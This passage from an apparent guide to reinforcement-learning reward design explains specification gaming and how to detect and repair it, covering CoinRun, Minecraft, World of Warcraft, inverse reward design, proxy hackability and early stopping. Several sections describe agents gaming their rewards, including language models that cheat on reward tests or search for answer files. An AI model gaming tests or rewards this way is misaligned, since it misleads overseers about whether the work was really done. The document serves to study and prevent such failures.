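In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is generally not the goal of a trained policy. Reward acts during training, when it strengthens whatever computations led to it. A player can end up seeking coins, or going right, without any internal notion of reward. On this view, it can be a mistake to ask which reward function a policy maximises, because the policy may consist of habits and preferences that no single reward function summarises neatly.

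CoinRun supports the basic point, since the players earned rewards only for coins but learned to do something else. Even the players that learned to chase a moved coin are not evidence that a policy can aim at reward, because taking the coin earned the reward in all of those levels. To separate the two, a researcher would need levels in which taking the coin earned nothing.

However, some programs do use predicted reward to choose their moves. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, searches through possible moves and compares the rewards it predicts for them. Language models may be another exception, because they can read about scoring and reason about it. Some of the models in Roth and colleagues' games searched for the files that held the answer, although that could also be a habit from earlier training.

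A more practical objection is that assuming a player will maximise its reward often predicts its behaviour well, whatever is going on inside it. Someone who had worked out the points available in CoastRunners could have predicted the circling boat. The assumption works best in the game used for training, after the player has explored enough. Turner's point matters most when the player enters a new situation, where the designer should test the policy directly instead of inferring its goal from the reward function.

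### The Minecraft player that looks for trees

The Minecraft player that OpenAI trained to make a diamond pickaxe is a good test case. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, compared it with other players on 30 tasks, such as building a snow golem. They remark that wherever they placed it, it first looked for trees and prepared to mine diamonds, though they give no count of how often this happened.

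The player gathers wood first because of its reward function, though the behaviour looks like a fixation. It always started with nothing, and every route to a diamond pickaxe begins with wood. It also can't take instructions, so Cai and colleagues couldn't tell it that they wanted a snow golem. Several explanations predict the same opening. The player may be pursuing logs for their own sake, collecting them as the first step towards the pickaxe, or simply repeating what people do at the start of the videos it imitated.

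We can separate these explanations by giving the player the logs it would otherwise have to collect. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) started the player with enough logs for a crafting table. On the first attempt, it dropped the logs from its inventory and went to find trees. They then needed more than 500 episodes to see this happen again. In most other episodes, the player used the logs and carried on with the task. Its usual behaviour therefore counts against a simple desire to chop trees, but an observer who had stopped after the first episode would have concluded the opposite.

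They also gave the player an iron pickaxe and placed the player in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earned about 20 times as much reward as chopping a log. The player chose the tree in one run and the ore in the other. Two runs are too few to show which the player preferred, since one choice of each is compatible with almost any underlying preference.

In a third experiment, Jucys and colleagues fixed a villager in brown clothes beneath some leaves. The player punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to the player mistaking the villager for a tree trunk, and call it goal misgeneralisation. It could equally count as limited skill, because the player may have been pursuing the right object and failed to recognise it. A preliminary trial fits that reading. The player is normally more than 99.99% certain when it attacks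 a real tree in front of it, and when the researchers blocked any attack with a certainty below 99%, it left the villager alone. However, the block also left the player unable to finish its task.

CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because the players ran past coins in plain view and there was nothing else they could have mistaken for a coin. A researcher could classify the villager case properly by training the player to tell villagers from trees and seeing whether the attacks stop.

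### Human players in World of Warcraft

Researchers can seldom change the game when they study human players, but large records of play exist. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used three years of records from the online game World of Warcraft, covering more than 70,000 players. The records include each player's location every ten minutes, along with details such as level and guild (a lasting group of players). The researchers treated each choice of where to go next as an action.

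They assumed that players care about five things in different proportions: advancing in level, competing against other people, long-term relationships, teamwork, and escapism. They measured escapism by how long and how regularly someone plays. For each motive, they first trained a network to estimate the future reward of every move for a player who cared about nothing else. They then looked for the weights on the five motives that made the players' actual choices look best.

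The second step infers the weights from the player's choices. Suppose a player can do a dungeon worth 2 for advancement and 5 for teamwork, or a solo quest worth 4 for advancement and 1 for teamwork, and chooses the dungeon. If advancement has weight a and teamwork has weight t, then 2a + 5t must be at least 4a + t, so t is at least half of a. If the weights add up to 1, t is at least a third. Each further choice narrows the range. When choices contradict one another, the method picks the weights that minimize the total shortfall, the amount by which chosen activities score below rejected ones. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also excludes the zero reward, which would otherwise fit any set of choices.

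| Motive | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advancement | 0.40 |
| Relationships | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | 0.12 |
| Competition | 0.10 |

With these weights, the model predicted the next move correctly 56.5% of the time, though a player might have more than a hundred places to choose from. Small random changes to the weights reduced its accuracy to 52.5%. A model in which players cared only about advancement was correct 45.9% of the time, and one that copied past choices without inferring any reward was correct 31.0% of the time. These results are decent evidence that players want more than advancement, but weaker evidence for the exact weights, because other combinations might predict nearly as well.

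The weights also depend on units. The model measures competition by the number of visits to fighting areas and advancement by speed relative to the average. If each visit counted as two, the weight on competition needed to explain the same choices would halve, before rescaling, even though the players' preferences had not changed.

In November 2008 the game's publisher raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the estimated weight on advancement rose sharply. Wang, Sun and Zheng present this as a change in motivation, but the update may only have let players act on preferences they already had. Players at level 70 had previously been unable to advance, so their earlier behaviour showed little about how much they wanted to. The update was in effect an intervention, though not a clean one, because it changed several features at once.

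The model also can't distinguish an unusual goal from poor play, as Wang, Sun and Zheng acknowledge. Some people spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and level up slowly. They may enjoy the quests, or they may not know a faster way to level up, and the records look the same in both cases.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer's reward function is itself a piece of behaviour, and we can draw inferences from it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a player should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had certain environments in mind and chose a reward that produces good behaviour there. In symbols,

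P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well, judged by the true goal, a player following the written reward does in the designer's environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible goal. Goals that would have led to the same behaviour in the designer's environment remain about equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote down.

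Suppose the designer of the small example wrote a reward of 1 for each piece of wood, 1 for the table and 1 for the pickaxe, but had in mind a world where the tree yields only one piece of wood. The best play in that world is to make the pickaxe, whether the designer values all three events or only the pickaxe. The player then enters the usual world, where wood regrows, and considers both goals equally likely.

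| Plan | If all three events matter | If only the pickaxe matters | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather wood for 100 steps | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the pickaxe, then gather wood | 19 | 1 | 1 |

A player that takes the written reward literally will gather wood. One that maximises the average is indifferent, because both plans average 10. One that chooses by the worst case will make the pickaxe.

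Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a world of grass, dirt and targets, but the test world also had lava on 5% of its squares, which the reward didn't cover. A player that took this reward literally might walk straight through the lava. A player using their method reasoned that the designer could have intended any value for lava, and mostly went round it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, because the player headed for targets that both sensors recognised. It did less well when the player saw the terrain only through a classifier that had been trained without lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

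A player that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the player should ask the designer about such cases. They tested their method only with simulated designers, in small worlds and with simple reward functions. The method also requires the player to work out the best behaviour under many possible rewards, which would be very slow in a game like Minecraft.

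*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the designer's own environment. That assumption was false in CoastRunners, because the boat circled in the game for which OpenAI had chosen the reward. A player that made the assumption there would have taken circling as evidence of what the designer wanted.

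## Testing and repairing a reward function

Methods that treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants work only if the reward leads to good play in the game the designer had in mind. The designer can check part of this with arithmetic before training a player, and the rest by watching the player train.

### Ranking plans before training

The designer writes down the intended course of play and several bad ones, works out what each would earn, and rejects any reward function under which a bad plan earns more than the intended one. Suppose the small example also has a deep river, where a player can drown at step 3 and end the episode. The designer is considering three reward functions, all of which give 0.2 for wood, 1 for a table and 1 for a pickaxe. The first gives these rewards every time, the second gives them only once, and the third gives them only once but also deducts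 0.1 on every step to encourage speed. Without discounting, the plans earn the following.

| Plan | Every time | Once | Once, minus 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the pickaxe, then stand still | 2.2 | 2.2 | −7.8 |
| Make the pickaxe, then build tables | 11.8 | 2.2 | −7.8 |
| Build tables for 100 steps | 12.0 | 1.2 | −8.8 |
| Drown at step 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

If the rewards come every time, the best plan is to build tables and never make a pickaxe. With the deduction, the best plan on the list is to drown immediately. Only the "once" reward passes the test. It would also give 2.2 to a player that made the pickaxe and then drowned, but that plan isn't on the list. The test covers only plans that someone has thought of, so collections of past exploits are a good source of plans to add.

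This simple test would have caught mistakes in published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines reward functions that researchers had used to train self-driving cars, and compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions studied in detail, and under seven of those nine, the crash had a higher return than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

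A reward function also determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a player earns 10 points for finishing a level immediately, or 15 for going back for coins first, but gets 0 if time runs out. Going back earns more on average when the chance of finishing in time is above 10/15, or 67%. To make going back worthwhile only when that chance is at least 95%, the designer must cut the reward for the coins from 5 points to about 0.5. By the same calculation, even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

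With many plans, it helps to have a single number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of plans that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose the designer of the small example likes the two pickaxe plans equally, prefers both to building tables, and prefers anything to drowning. The coefficient is then 0.18 for rewards given every time, 1 for rewards given once, and −0.20 for the version with the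 deduction.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if all the plans start from the same situations. In a small test with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41% more successful at choosing a reward function that trained a good player, and 82% of them preferred having it. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a reward function that gets 50 harmless pairs right and one disastrous pair wrong still scores 0.96.

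### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Passing the ranking test doesn't prove that a reward function is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If J₁ is the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward, this means that there are two policies π and π′ with

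J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the higher-scoring set is worth at least as much to the owner.

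This changes when policies can be random. Suppose the designer cares only about the pickaxe and uses the reward function that passed the test in the table. A player that makes the pickaxe in half of its episodes and does nothing in the rest averages 1.1 points, while one that always stops after making the table earns 1.2. The proxy therefore ranks the player that never makes a pickaxe higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy has this problem when the player can use any stochastic policy, one that may choose actions at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. This is possible because the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state,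 and random choices allow tiny adjustments to these frequencies.

Ignoring policies that do badly on the proxy doesn't help, and neither does ignoring very random ones, because small adjustments are still possible among those that remain. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and isn't equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that ranks some policies in the opposite order, and stops where two policies tie. The resulting proxy isn't guaranteed to be easier to write or to learn from.

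Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble, because training may never reach the two policies in the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and proposes a threshold for the true reward instead. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this alternative starts with a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

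Suppose the reference is a player that makes the pickaxe in a quarter of its episodes, and that the correlation holds. Giving the rewards every time fails the new test, because the best plan is then to build only tables. If the rewards are given only once, the best plan always includes the pickaxe, so the test is passed. This test is closer to what a designer usually wants to know, which is whether thorough training would make things worse.

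### Tracking something the player isn't paid for

No calculation can rule out every exploit, so the designer also has to look for them during training. The basic method is to track the intended goal with a measure that doesn't affect the reward, and plot the two together. In the small example, this measure could be the share of episodes that end with the player holding a pickaxe. If the reward rises while the measure falls, the designer should pause training and watch some episodes.

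Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the two numbers diverge as players become more capable. Nobody had varied ability alone in the cases of faulty achievement checks. Pan and colleagues did so by training neural networks of different sizes, up to 10,000 times larger than the smallest, on the same task and reward. They wrote nine proxies for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

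For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. In one simulation of cars joining a highway, the goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car were stuck.

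Four of the proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these failed. Another four measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of journey time, and three of them failed. The last measured speed on only part of the road, and it also failed. Nine examples chosen by the researchers can't establish a rule, but they suggest that choosing the right events matters more than getting the amounts exactly right.

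In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river. Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some networks, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

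The choice of true reward can also be debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more overall, even after allowing for fewer hospital visits. A patient who could afford the treatment might still prefer the lower risk.

Choosing a proxy that is strongly correlated with the goal may not prevent a player from exploiting it. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their cases, including several in which the player exploited the reward. The correlation was weaker late in training than at the beginning, but still high.

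They also tried to detect failing players automatically by comparing each player's actions with those of a smaller, trusted player. In the best result, a detector rated a bad player as more suspicious than a good one 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so these detectors can't replace a direct measure of the goal.

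Language models can follow the same pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model whose pass rate on the test used for its reward rose to 86%. On a stricter test that did not count toward its reward, the pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. The model began to reason about exploits at about step 103 and cheated persistently from about step 164. The pass rate on the stricter test therefore began to fall about 60 steps before the persistent cheating, a warning that the rewarded test did not provide.

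Even a measure that isn't part of the reward can miss problems that are obvious in a recording. When the StarCraft players ran out of bounds, they did win more battles, and their designers noticed the problem only by watching the play. A designer with little time should start with the highest-reward episodes, since an exploit worth learning usually brings a high reward, and then watch a random sample.

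### Stopping early

If the true reward rises and then falls, the designer could try to stop training when it peaks. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated how often this happens and when to stop. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They generated artificial games, most with no more than a few hundred states. For each game they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the player pursued the proxy harder.

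The explanation is geometric. Suppose a walker wants to go as far north as possible, but the proxy rewards movement toward the east-northeast. Walking that way takes the walker somewhat north at first, until it meets a wall running from northwest to southeast. It can still gain proxy reward by sliding southeast along the wall, but this moves it back south. In a real game, the walls are the limits on how often a policy can take each action in each state.

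To use Karwowski and colleagues' rule, the designer must estimate θ, the largest angle by which the proxy's direction could differ from the true one. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain).

The change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new action frequencies. For the walker, θ is 67.5°, so it should stop when its rate of gain falls below 92% of the maximum. At the wall the rate drops to 38%, so the walker stops there, before it loses any ground.

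The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but players lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of game. This is because the rule stops training as soon as the reward under any function within the angle θ might fall, when the true reward would often have kept rising. If the designer's estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Action frequencies are also hard to estimate in a large game.

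A cruder version works in any game. The designer saves copies of the player during training and keeps the one that does best on the unrewarded measure. Some of its apparent advantage will be luck. If 20 copies each succeed half the time and the designer tests each on 100 episodes, the best will appear to succeed about 59% of the time. The designer should therefore test the chosen copy again on new episodes.

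Another approach, described in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to train a player simultaneously against all the proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This gives the player less reason to exploit the quirks of any single proxy.

### Choosing a repair

When a player finds an exploit, the designer first needs to know whether the reward function encourages it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests editing a recorded episode as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then computing the return of both versions. If the original earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole. Otherwise, the cause may be poor exploration, limited skill or a wrongly learned goal. The designer can distinguish these by changing the game.

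| Repair | When it is suitable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payment | The reward function favours the exploit | Another event may now pay too much |
| Change the environment | The fault exists only in the training game | The player may exploit the fault if it meets it elsewhere |
| Add a constraint | A program can detect the exploit reliably | The player may use an exploit that the constraint doesn't cover |
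| Use human judgement | People can recognise the goal but can't define it | The player may exploit whatever the judges can't see |

Changing the reward is often the easiest repair, but a designer who keeps adjusting it until the current player behaves well may end up with a reward function that suits only that player. Muslimani and colleagues warn that such a function can become too specific to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. It is safer to add each new exploit to the list of plans and rank the whole list again after every change.

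Designers can also change the environment instead of the reward function, as the StarCraft team did when it changed the boundary that its players had been running across. This works well if the finished player will never encounter the original fault. Changing either the reward function or the environment can leave other faults in place. For example, stopping the StarCraft players from farming shields would not have stopped them from running out of bounds.

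### A constraint in a cleaning game

A constraint limits or penalises particular actions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests one on a simulated robot in a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can pick up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor that counts the squares, excluding the bin, that don't look dirty. Picking up dirt and covering it both raise the count, but the designer cares only about dirt that reaches the bin.

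Osei first ran a version of the ranking test with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A robot that covered dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and delivered no patches, while an honest one averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6. The proxy therefore gave no incentive to clean honestly rather than cover dirt.

Osei then trained one robot on the sensor's count and another on the same count with a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. Both also received potential-based shaping rewards. The final policies had the following results on a single fixed layout.

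| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

Every patch that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot. The rise in the sensor score therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. For the robot with the penalty, this gives 3 = 2 + 1, so it was still carrying one patch at the end, although Osei writes that it abandoned none. The other robot's sensor score rose by 3, from 20 to 23, but Osei's accounts give a rise of 2.

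The equation also implies that if a program ends the episode or blocks further cheating after K penalised events, the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the sensor score minus K. Osei did not test this stricter version.

The same equation limits what the result can show, because the rise in the sensor score minus the number of penalised events equals the number of deliveries. A designer who can detect every penalised event therefore already knows enough to reward deliveries directly. The method would be more useful where a program can detect cheating but not success.

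The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the robot with the penalty trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the other, and learned from recordings of honest cleaning. These recordings made up half of each batch of its training data. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them, and the robot's deliveries fell back toward the level of the robot without the penalty. The penalty may have discouraged covering, but the robot apparently needed the recordings to learn what to do instead.

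*RLVP* (2026) gives four conditions for adding a penalty:

- There is a concrete action to penalise, which a program can verify, and not just a lack of progress.
- The reward for the outcome remains the main reason to complete the task.
- The player gets credit for the acceptable alternative.
- The player can reach that alternative early in training, and can't easily fake it.

Osei's robot had trouble meeting the last condition because it rarely completed a delivery by chance. In *RLVP*'s own experiment, adding a penalty to the outcome reward cut destructive actions to a sixth. The agents also issued more productive commands, so the penalty had not simply made them passive.

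### What human judgement leaves open

Human judges can recognise good behaviour without having to define it, but they can misread what they see. The 2017 robot hand, for example, only appeared to grasp objects. OpenAI's researchers said that adding depth cues had dealt with "this particular problem", but the hand was still rewarded for whatever looked right to the judges. It might next have learned to press the object against the table, which could look like a firm grip in a short clip even if the hand couldn't lift anything.

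A measure left out of the reward, such as whether the object rises when the hand does, would expose both tricks. A simulator can easily compute this, so the designer could also use it as the reward. But if it is left out, the agent isn't trained to maximize it, so it remains an independent check on the judges.

People are also too slow to judge every step, so researchers often train a network to predict their judgements and use its predictions as the reward, which adds another proxy. Pan and colleagues mention Atari players that earned high scores from a predictor that had stopped learning, but low actual scores. In another case, a player of the tennis-like game Pong kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

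### When a designer may stop testing

Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives should "remain untrusted" even after extensive testing. The theorem about hackable proxies supports this, since almost every proxy permits some exploit in principle. A designer still has to stop somewhere, and it seems reasonable to do so for a particular player when all of these are true:

- The reward function ranks the intended plan above every other plan on the list, including all the exploits found so far.
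- The unpaid measure has not fallen while the reward was rising.
- The recordings that earned the most show the intended play.
- Someone who tried to cheat on purpose found no new way to do it.
- A longer training run and a larger network did not bring a new drop in the unpaid measure.

The last test takes the most resources, but the abrupt drops Pan and colleagues found show why it is worthwhile. Good results with small networks were a poor guide to how larger ones would behave. For the same reason, the designer should test again after any change to the network, the length of training or the game.

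An exploit can also come back after it disappears. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes language models that moved from honest solutions back to cheating during training. The researchers suspected that honest solutions earned the models too little reward. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, the cheating returned sooner. On easier problems, one of the two models tested never went back to cheating, but the other did. A designer who makes a task harder should therefore check for old exploits as well as new ones.

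### What to report about a trained player

Published reports often omit information that readers need to judge a player. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* covers in detail, eight used reward shaping. None of the eight clearly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward, and only three reported the return.

A useful report can be short. The following one describes an imaginary player of the small example.

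| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 0.2 for the first wood, 1 for the first table and 1 for the first pickaxe; no shaping |
| Episode and discounting | 100 steps, or until the player drowns; γ = 0.99 |
| Reward earned | 2.0 of a possible 2.2 on average, without discounting |
| Unpaid measure | Holding a pickaxe at the end in 84% of 1,000 new episodes, averaged over five training runs |
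| Exploits found | When tables earned a reward every time, players in all five runs built tables until time ran out |
| Repairs made | Each event now earns a reward once; the designer retrained all five players from the start |
| Remaining doubts | The player drowns after making the pickaxe in 3% of episodes; nobody has tested it on other maps |

The designer should include already repaired exploits in the report, because someone else may reuse the old reward function or build a similar game. The designer should also state how many training runs they examined, including those in which nothing went wrong.
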